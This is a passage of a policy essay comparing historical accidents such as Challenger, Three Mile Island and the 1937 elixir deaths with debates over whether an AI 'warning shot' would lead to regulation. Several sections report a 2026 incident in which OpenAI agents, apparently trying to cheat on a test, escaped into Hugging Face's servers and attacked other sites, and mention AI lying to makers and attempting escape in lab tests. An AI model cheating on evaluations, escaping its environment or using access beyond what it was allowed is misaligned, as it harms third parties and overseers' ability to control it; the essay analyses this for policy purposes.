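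The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, though it could understandably reassure people. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 25 on each flight, the program would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

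The main objection to Vaughan is that some people never came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his superiors in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill a crew. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying in weather much colder than on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers did this to accommodate a major customer, which sounds more like ordinary business pressure than a shared failure to see the danger.

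Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years of flights with damaged rings than for the night before the final launch. By then the engineers had said clearly what they feared, though they couldn't prove it with the data they had. This difference affects the remedy, because an organization that has stopped noticing a danger needs outsiders to look at its records, while one whose managers overrule worried engineers needs to give those engineers more power.

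Leaders can also affect what people notice. Research on NASA, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

### Why a small accident can alarm people

Paul Slovic's idea of signal value helps explain the alarm over Three Mile Island. He pointed out that a train wreck can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond their families and friends, because people are familiar with trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that something worse is coming.

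Slovic and his colleagues based this on surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, how well scientists understood them and whether they could kill many people at once. Most of the differences in the ratings reflected how much dread a hazard inspired and how unfamiliar it was. Nuclear power scored high on both. Because the surveys measure attitudes separately from any particular accident, we don't have to infer "signal value" from the same alarm we are using it to explain.

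Early airplanes are a partial exception. They were very unfamiliar machines, but the deaths drew crowds instead of driving them away. Most spectators probably never expected to fly, so they had no reason to see a crash as something that could happen to them. That changed once airlines needed them as passengers.

### News coverage and policy windows

An accident can alarm the public only if the public hears about it, and that can be a matter of luck. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting heavily and did not mention the storm. The United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India on a quieter day. The networks reported it, and two days later the American ambassador made the declaration that released aid.

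Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was typical, using 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters get more coverage and more relief, so comparing disasters that got coverage with those that didn't wouldn't isolate the effect of coverage. They instead used the Olympic Games and a measure of how busy the news was, the minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, because both affect coverage but have nothing to do with how much help the victims need.

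About 10 percent of the disasters made the evening news and about 20 percent received American relief. When the top three news stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. About three of every four disasters that lost coverage also lost relief.

During the Olympics, a disaster's chance of news coverage fell by 5 percentage points and its chance of relief by 6. If lost coverage were the only cause, the chance of relief could not have fallen more than the chance of coverage, so either the estimates are rough or the Games also distracted officials directly. Eisensee and Strömberg tested for distraction by leaving out the most politically charged Games, and the pattern remained. Their best estimate is that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 points for borderline newsworthy disasters, with a wide margin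 of error. For the average disaster, the effect was probably no more than 16 points.

News coverage depended much more on the type of disaster than on the number of deaths. A drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got a lot of foreign coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold got less. More deaths did bring more coverage. This bias fits the contrast between boiler explosions, which newspapers could report the next day, and lead from exhaust, which never produced a single event to report.

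These studies show that attention affects easy decisions. An ambassador acting alone could declare a disaster, which until 2002 immediately released at most $25,000. A safety law needs majorities in both houses of Congress and can cost an industry millions. News coverage alone is much less likely to produce such a law, and 40 years of reports about car crashes didn't produce one.

John Kingdon's theory of policy windows helps explain what is needed besides a warning. Kingdon thought a new policy requires a recognized problem, a ready remedy, political will, and someone to connect the three. The Option Space applies this to the ozone layer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, and the chemical industry held off regulation for ten years. By the time researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had a framework for a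 treaty and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, then pushed for a strong agreement inside an administration that usually opposed regulation. Governments signed one in 1987.

Kingdon's theory is hard to disprove because it is easy to find a policy window behind any law that passed. Thomas Birkland's comparison of disasters is a better test because it includes disasters that changed little. In his comparison, the disasters that led to better policy were those for which experts had prepared beforehand. After earthquakes, members of Congress discussed how to limit damage from the next one, because seismologists and engineers had organized and had proposals to offer. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and the discussion after them was more about relief.

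### Why politicians wait for the disaster

Preparing for a disaster wins politicians few votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes for the president's party from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county so that places that always vote one way or always flood wouldn't distort the result. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness.

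Yet preparedness was the better use of money. Each dollar spent on it prevented an estimated $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The four-year saving could plausibly be anywhere from less than $2 to about $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The saving is also an average, so if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next one would save less.

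One possible reason is that voters cannot see the damage a flood wall prevents. Another is that relief mostly goes to individuals as direct payments, while a flood wall protects everybody. A third is that the flood wall's benefits arrive after a president has left office, so a successor gets the credit. Healy and Malhotra tested this third explanation by looking only at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters didn't reward those either.

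Their study is about floods and storms, where taxpayers bear the cost. Safety rules mostly put the cost on companies, which have lobbyists, so the incentive to wait may be even stronger. If Congress had passed its drug bill in 1935 with a requirement to test new medicines, 105 people would probably have survived, but voters would not have known to give anyone credit for it.

### When carrying on was right

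Carrying on after the first deaths was not always a mistake. Airplanes, cars and steamboats brought enormous benefits, and a country that had banned each of them at that point would have been poorer and probably less healthy. According to a 1980 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, a long fall in living standards must eventually shorten lives, so the pursuit of absolute safety defeats itself. The essay also criticizes Congress for acting at any cost and thinking only afterwards. The steamboat law of 1838 was hasty, but its fault was that it did too little.

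The other part of the defense is that accidents taught engineers things they could not have worked out on paper. Nobody in 1908 could have calculated how a vibrating propeller, a bracing wire and a rudder would affect one another in flight. The Wrights learned this from the crash that killed Selfridge, and they fixed the problem within a year. The air mail service improved its airplanes in much the same way.

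*Averting Catastrophe*, a book reviewed in The Scientist, makes a version of this case. It examines how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and concludes that regulators followed a "surprisingly intelligent process". The research had started from the common assumption that the country had botched the regulation of risky technologies. The book's conclusion defends regulators who take precautions and correct their mistakes, but it doesn't excuse people who learn of a fault and leave it alone.

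The defense therefore depends on somebody finding the cause and telling everyone who needs to know. The Royal Aero Club did this in 1912 by publishing its accident reports in a magazine. Babcock & Wilcox did not do it after Davis-Besse, so the crew at Three Mile Island repeated the mistake. The makers also have to act on the lesson. Delagrange's death in 1910 could be defended as the way people learned that a Blériot's wings were weak, but they learned nothing new from Le Blon's death three months later or from the 346 deaths near Paris in 1974.

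It also depends on there being no safer way to learn. The Franklin Institute blew up boilers in a quarry, without putting passengers at risk, and John Stapp tested the effects of a violent stop on himself. Testing the elixir on a few animals would have shown that it was toxic. Pilots knew that flying could kill them, but when a company skips a safer test that is available, its customers become test subjects without knowing it. The product's benefits don't justify that.

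Finally, the harm has to be visible while it is still small. An early airplane crash usually killed one or two people, and everybody knew the same day. Leaded gasoline, by contrast, had been on sale for more than 50 years by the time researchers could measure what low levels of lead did to children.

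## The arguments over whether AI warning shots will lead to action

People who worry about AI had argued about warning shots for years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some expected governments to act once an AI system did visible damage. Others expected an accident to change little, or even speed up AI development. Several of the main arguments date from before July 2026, so we can compare them with the attack and the older cases.

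### Why an accident might change little

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats COVID-19 as a practice run for how governments would handle an AI accident. In early 2021 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had urged effective altruists to do everything they could to improve governments' handling of biological risks. The obvious test was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought this should be far easier than limiting AI, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and only a handful of researchers wanted to continue the work. No global ban followed. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to respond well to an AI accident has to explain why sensible advisers will have much more influence by then.

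This failure is a problem for the idea that rules come quickly when powerful people have little to lose from them, as was true of a ban. But scientists never agreed on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, whereas in the cases where rules came quickly, people agreed early on the cause.

Readers of Soares's post objected that COVID-19 is only one example. Governments had prepared for the Y2K computer bug, helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War and tracked dangerous asteroids, all without waiting for a catastrophe. A defender of the post replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That may be true, but the argument then depends on how hard the AI problem is, which the response to COVID-19 doesn't show.

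One reader suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to slow down without any new policy, perhaps for a couple of years. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, but only for weeks.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that people will recognize a warning when they see one. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is only promising to believe in the risk once something convinces them. Gwern also expects early failures to look clumsy. In 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened its users, and people found this funny because it couldn't carry out the threats. Gwern compares this to a small child threatening to kill you, which is funny only because nearly all children grow into normal adults, while nobody knows whether AI systems will turn out to be similarly harmless. Microsoft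 patched the chatbot, and people got used to its successors.

The case of the shuttle engineers who got used to damaged O-rings supports this argument, but Three Mile Island is evidence against it, since the public took that accident very seriously even though it killed nobody. OpenAI didn't dismiss the July attack either. It called the attack a warning shot, though it soon released another model.

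A campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that an accident works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped paying attention. She therefore wants campaigners to teach the public about AI risk before any accident happens.

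Early airplane crashes were treated roughly this way, with each death explained separately. But in 1937 the American Medical Association's laboratory identified diethylene glycol within days, even though hardly anyone outside medicine could have said why it was dangerous. Investigators whom officials trust may matter more than a well-informed public. In her example, that would mean someone who could compare deaths across hospitals.

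The online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that Soares co-wrote, points to warnings that people have already ignored. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its makers or trying to escape. Researchers have since seen both in laboratory tests, and the companion describes the reaction as "a collective shrug". The 2026 attack, in which AI escaped from a test into another company's servers, led to bills, hearings and a state lawsuit, so it was apparently harder to dismiss than the escape attempts in laboratories.

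### Eight criteria and the Hugging Face attack

Some writers who want an immediate halt to work on more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. They used seven of them to grade several possible events, including a pandemic, military uses of AI and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. (They left out the eighth, whether a policy is ready, because it depends little on the event.)

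A pandemic would be frightening, sudden and unexpected, but it might be impossible to prove that AI had helped to create it. The attacker could split the work among several accounts and models, and the developer might not have kept records of it. Doctors would also use AI to fight the disease, which would be an argument for more AI. Similarly, an army that finds targets faster with AI will want better AI.

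The writers thought cyberattacks more likely, since criminals and governments already carry them out. But people might not notice one unless it disrupted their lives. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages in the southeastern United States, got far more attention than a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. People might also respond to an AI-assisted attack by buying AI defenses.

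The paper does not cover an AI system escaping human control, which it leaves for later work. The table grades the Hugging Face attack on all eight criteria, using the paper's three grades.

| Criterion | What it requires | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent worse | Uncertain | No catastrophe has happened, but nobody knows how much time is left |
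| Visceral | People feel its impact | Uncertain | It alarmed experts, but nobody died and no essential service failed |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Pass | The attack took days, and OpenAI admitted responsibility about a week later |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their beliefs | Uncertain | Specialists had predicted such attacks, but much of the public had not heard of them |
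| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Pass | OpenAI confirmed that its own models did it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain | Many people want AI slowed, but few want it stopped |
| Response available | A suitable policy is ready, and easier ones have failed | Uncertain | Bills existed, but the main one might not cover tests |

Attribution was the easiest criterion to grade. According to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?*, Hugging Face suspected an autonomous AI agent before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. People still disagree about whether the models or the test setup deserve more of the blame, but this criterion covers only whether they think AI was involved.

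How visceral the incident was depends on whose reaction counts. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". Altman ran the company responsible and understood what the agents had done. Most people never use Hugging Face, and the incident didn't disrupt their day.

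Backlash is the hardest to judge. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These votes show hostility to the AI industry, but much of it concerns electricity and water. It could make computing power scarcer, and so slow AI development, without leading any company to test its agents more safely.

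Members of Congress had proposals ready and quickly connected them to the attack. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to give more resources to the government's AI standards center, and that Representative Lori Trahan used later disclosures by Anthropic to press for the FRONTIER Act. But the criterion of a ready response also requires that easier policies have already failed. President Trump had ordered a voluntary review of new models only in June, so in July nobody could show that voluntary measures had been given a fair try.

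The older cases suggest that the criteria describe what leads to quick action better than what leads to eventual action. No sudden, unexpected accident led to the aviation law of 1926, and the car safety law of 1966 followed decades of road deaths that had become familiar. A defender of the criteria could reply that eventual action will be too late for AI.

Most of the historical cases would also fail their backlash criterion. The elixir deaths turned people against untested medicines, not against sulfanilamide, which patients kept taking as tablets. Most of the successful laws made a technology safer while its use kept growing. Leaded gasoline is closer to what these writers want, since governments eventually banned it for cars, but that took about 70 years.

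### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19 reaches a more conditional conclusion. It identifies five conditions under which a crisis is more likely to produce an international agreement:

- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
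- The governments' political interests are compatible.
- A remedy is ready.

Three Mile Island produced no treaty because the harm stayed in the United States, which could fix its own rules. Still, the inspection body that American plant owners set up became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. A national response can therefore help other countries years later, if there is time.

The Hugging Face attack only partly met these conditions. The cause was fairly clear, and California says that OpenAI's agents also targeted Australian government websites. But no international body has both the technical knowledge and the authority over AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had over nuclear power, and the United States and China are competing to lead in AI. Their agreement to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents is modest and imposes few duties, which is about what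 one would expect given the five conditions.

Four famous cases are too few to show that all five conditions are necessary, and the list is meant as a rough map, not a predictive model. The World Health Organization already existed when COVID-19 caused enormous harm in every region, yet governments needed more than three years to agree on a treaty. The list also applies less well to national laws such as the 1938 drug law, which needed neither cross-border harm nor a friendly foreign government.

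### The argument that leaders won't need a disaster

In a hopeful essay from the summer of 2026, one writer objects that the older accidents are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait while boilers burst or workers breathed lead, because their own lives weren't clearly at risk. A single AI accident could kill everyone, including them. The writer argues that if they understood this, they would treat AI like the threat of war, and gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off.

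The older cases partly support this. Senator Cutting's death in 1935 led his colleagues to investigate air safety, and a law followed three years later, though the airlines wanted one too. But the death of France's war minister in 1911 did not make his government lose interest in airplanes.

Nuclear weapons are a poor example for those who expect warning shots to lead to action. Governments understood the danger early and responded by building the bombs before their enemies could. After World War II, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details and built thousands more. Leaders who believe AI is extremely powerful might likewise conclude they must get it first.

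The argument also assumes that politicians will come to believe an AI accident could kill everyone, which many of them doubt. One reader replied that most people change such beliefs after a visceral experience rather than a prediction, and that the experience could be fictional, such as a realistic story, film or video game. The film *The China Syndrome* probably made Three Mile Island more frightening, but the reforms came only after the real accident.

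Still, Americans have become worried about AI without a mass disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults, and majorities of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some leaders of AI companies were also asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

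Voters' preferences are harder to turn into policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop, and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A law can't easily deliver both unless China slows down too.

### Accidents as lessons for engineers

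Another writer argues that this debate puts too much weight on public alarm, and that an accident is useful mainly because it gives engineers a real failure to study and, if possible, reproduce. Airplane crashes improve safety because investigators work out the details, not because each one shocks the public again. The writer thinks researchers can't make AI safe without experience of its use, fears that a permanent ban would require a totalitarian government, and concludes that the best remaining choice is to fix problems as they appear.

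The Wrights learned about their propeller this way, but the argument leaves out the need for someone with the power to make owners use the engineers' findings. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments on steamboat boilers in 1836, but Congress didn't require a pressure test until 1852. Crash investigators are useful partly because a regulator can order repairs.

The companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies raises a different problem, that AI engineers may not be able to learn enough from a failure. Its example of a failure that engineers did learn from is Apollo 1, the spacecraft that caught fire during a rehearsal in January 1967, killing its three astronauts. NASA concluded that a worn wire near a leaking coolant line probably started the fire and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When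 an AI system misbehaves, by contrast, developers usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

This is too pessimistic about investigations in general. The outside researchers learned a good deal about the July attack by reading the agents' messages, but they could not explain it as completely as NASA explained the fire. Nobody has found a faulty part that made some agents join an attack they had called wrong. OpenAI's main fix, training without a live internet connection, makes an escape harder but doesn't remove whatever led the agents to attempt one.

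### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

The greatest practical difference between AI and the earlier technologies is speed. Congress took 14 years to replace its weak steamboat law, but a boiler in 1852 still worked much like one in 1838. An AI law that took 14 years would apply to systems that nobody can now describe. Even eight and a half months, the time the drug law took in 1937 and 1938, is long when an AI company can release several models in a year. Supervision is also getting harder. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, the president of METR, that agents can now do work that would take human experts days. They act so quickly and in such volume that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them.

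Rapid change could also produce more warnings. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that developers keep replacing their models. A model that expected its makers to change its goals might attempt something before it could succeed. Today's systems are also very good at some tasks and bad at others, so one could easily overestimate its abilities and fail in public. These are reasonable grounds for expecting partial failures, but they don't show that people would interpret those failures correctly.

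A small AI failure may not resemble the large one people fear. According to the book's companion, an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. A system might show no clearly alarming behavior until it is dangerous. If so, counting the damage from accidents would badly underestimate the danger, much as counting sick drivers did with leaded gasoline. But the argument would also make it hard to treat any run of safe years as evidence of safety, so people who make it need other evidence that the danger is real.

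In every historical case, people also survived to correct their mistake. Even the DC-10's cargo door finally got a mandatory repair. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to fix the problem or record what happened. The historical record can't include such an accident, so a long record of recovery is weak evidence that people would recover from an AI disaster. This argument is irrelevant to anyone who thinks AI can't cause extinction. People could still learn from lesser disasters, as they have before, though those disasters would still do harm.

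Finally, people may respond to an AI accident by developing AI faster. An attack by a foreign government's AI would be an argument for building a stronger one, and the companies that make capable hacking agents also sell defenses against them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at the September hearing on rogue AI split over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

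Aviation had the same pressure, and governments kept buying airplanes through years of crashes because rival governments were buying them. This turned out reasonably well, since later models were safer and a crash killed only the people on or near one airplane. Faster development of AI could also bring better safety methods, but that is reassuring only if the methods improve before the systems become too capable to contain.

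### Preparing before the next accident

People on several sides of this argument agree that someone should prepare now. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that responses could easily go either way, so modest work beforehand might have a large effect. The history of earthquakes and hurricanes supports this, since Congress did more to reduce future damage where experts already had proposals.

One way to prepare is to draft laws early, which gives critics time to find flaws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to $2 million a day. Critics have had months to notice that, because of its exception for structured tests, the bill might not cover an attack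 like the one in July. They would not have had that time if Congress had passed the bill within a week.

Even when a bill is ready, Congress still has to pass it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a strong AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, and two-thirds of both houses to overcome a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democrats at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, but 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might get that many votes, and that Congress could attach other measures to bills the president can't easily refuse.

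A second proposal is for governments and companies to agree in advance on what would trigger stronger action. They would then choose a rule before knowing whom it would hurt. If the FAA had committed to grounding any new type of airliner after two fatal crashes within six months, it would not have spent three days in March 2019 waiting for evidence that the 737 MAX crashes were linked.

Good triggers for AI are hard to write. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that much stronger measures might become necessary, depending on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". He didn't say what that evidence would be, so people could argue indefinitely about whether it had appeared. A contributor to the forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggested a more specific trigger: catching a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained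 system, out of its developer's control. A trigger this narrow can miss alarming events of a slightly different kind. The July attack wouldn't count, because the agents were trying to cheat on an exam, not copy themselves. Companies can also change their own triggers. OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document in August, just as Astra approached the highest level of hacking ability defined in that document.

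The third proposal, incident reporting, has the best historical support. Examples include the Royal Aero Club's published reports and the warning that never reached Three Mile Island. Painter asked the Senate for more public reporting of what AI agents do, and several senators supported him.

The hearing's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, preferred to make developers liable for damage, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Liability would give companies a reason to prevent accidents that no official had foreseen. But the threat of lawsuits did little to prevent accidents under the steamboat law of 1838, partly because many owners couldn't pay. Liability might work better for ordinary break-ins involving AI, because AI companies are much richer than steamboat owners were. Still, no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do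 next.

Some objections concern the preparation itself. People who spend their time planning for an accident may begin to hope for one. The campaigner for a pause considers this hope callous and a distraction from preventing the accident. Researchers who believe the risks are very high may exaggerate ambiguous evidence, and *Preparing for a warning shot* acknowledges that some critics think they already have. Exaggeration could hurt their case, as it hurt Yandell Henderson's case against leaded gasoline.

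Another worry is that people no longer share enough news sources to agree on what an accident means. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now live in "different realities". Democrats and Republicans do differ on AI, but much less than on many political questions. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

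Preparation can also send a response in the wrong direction. The companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. The companion treats this as a precedent for turning a minor AI accident into a ban on superintelligence, but it is an uncomfortable one because those officials were well prepared and still invaded the wrong country.
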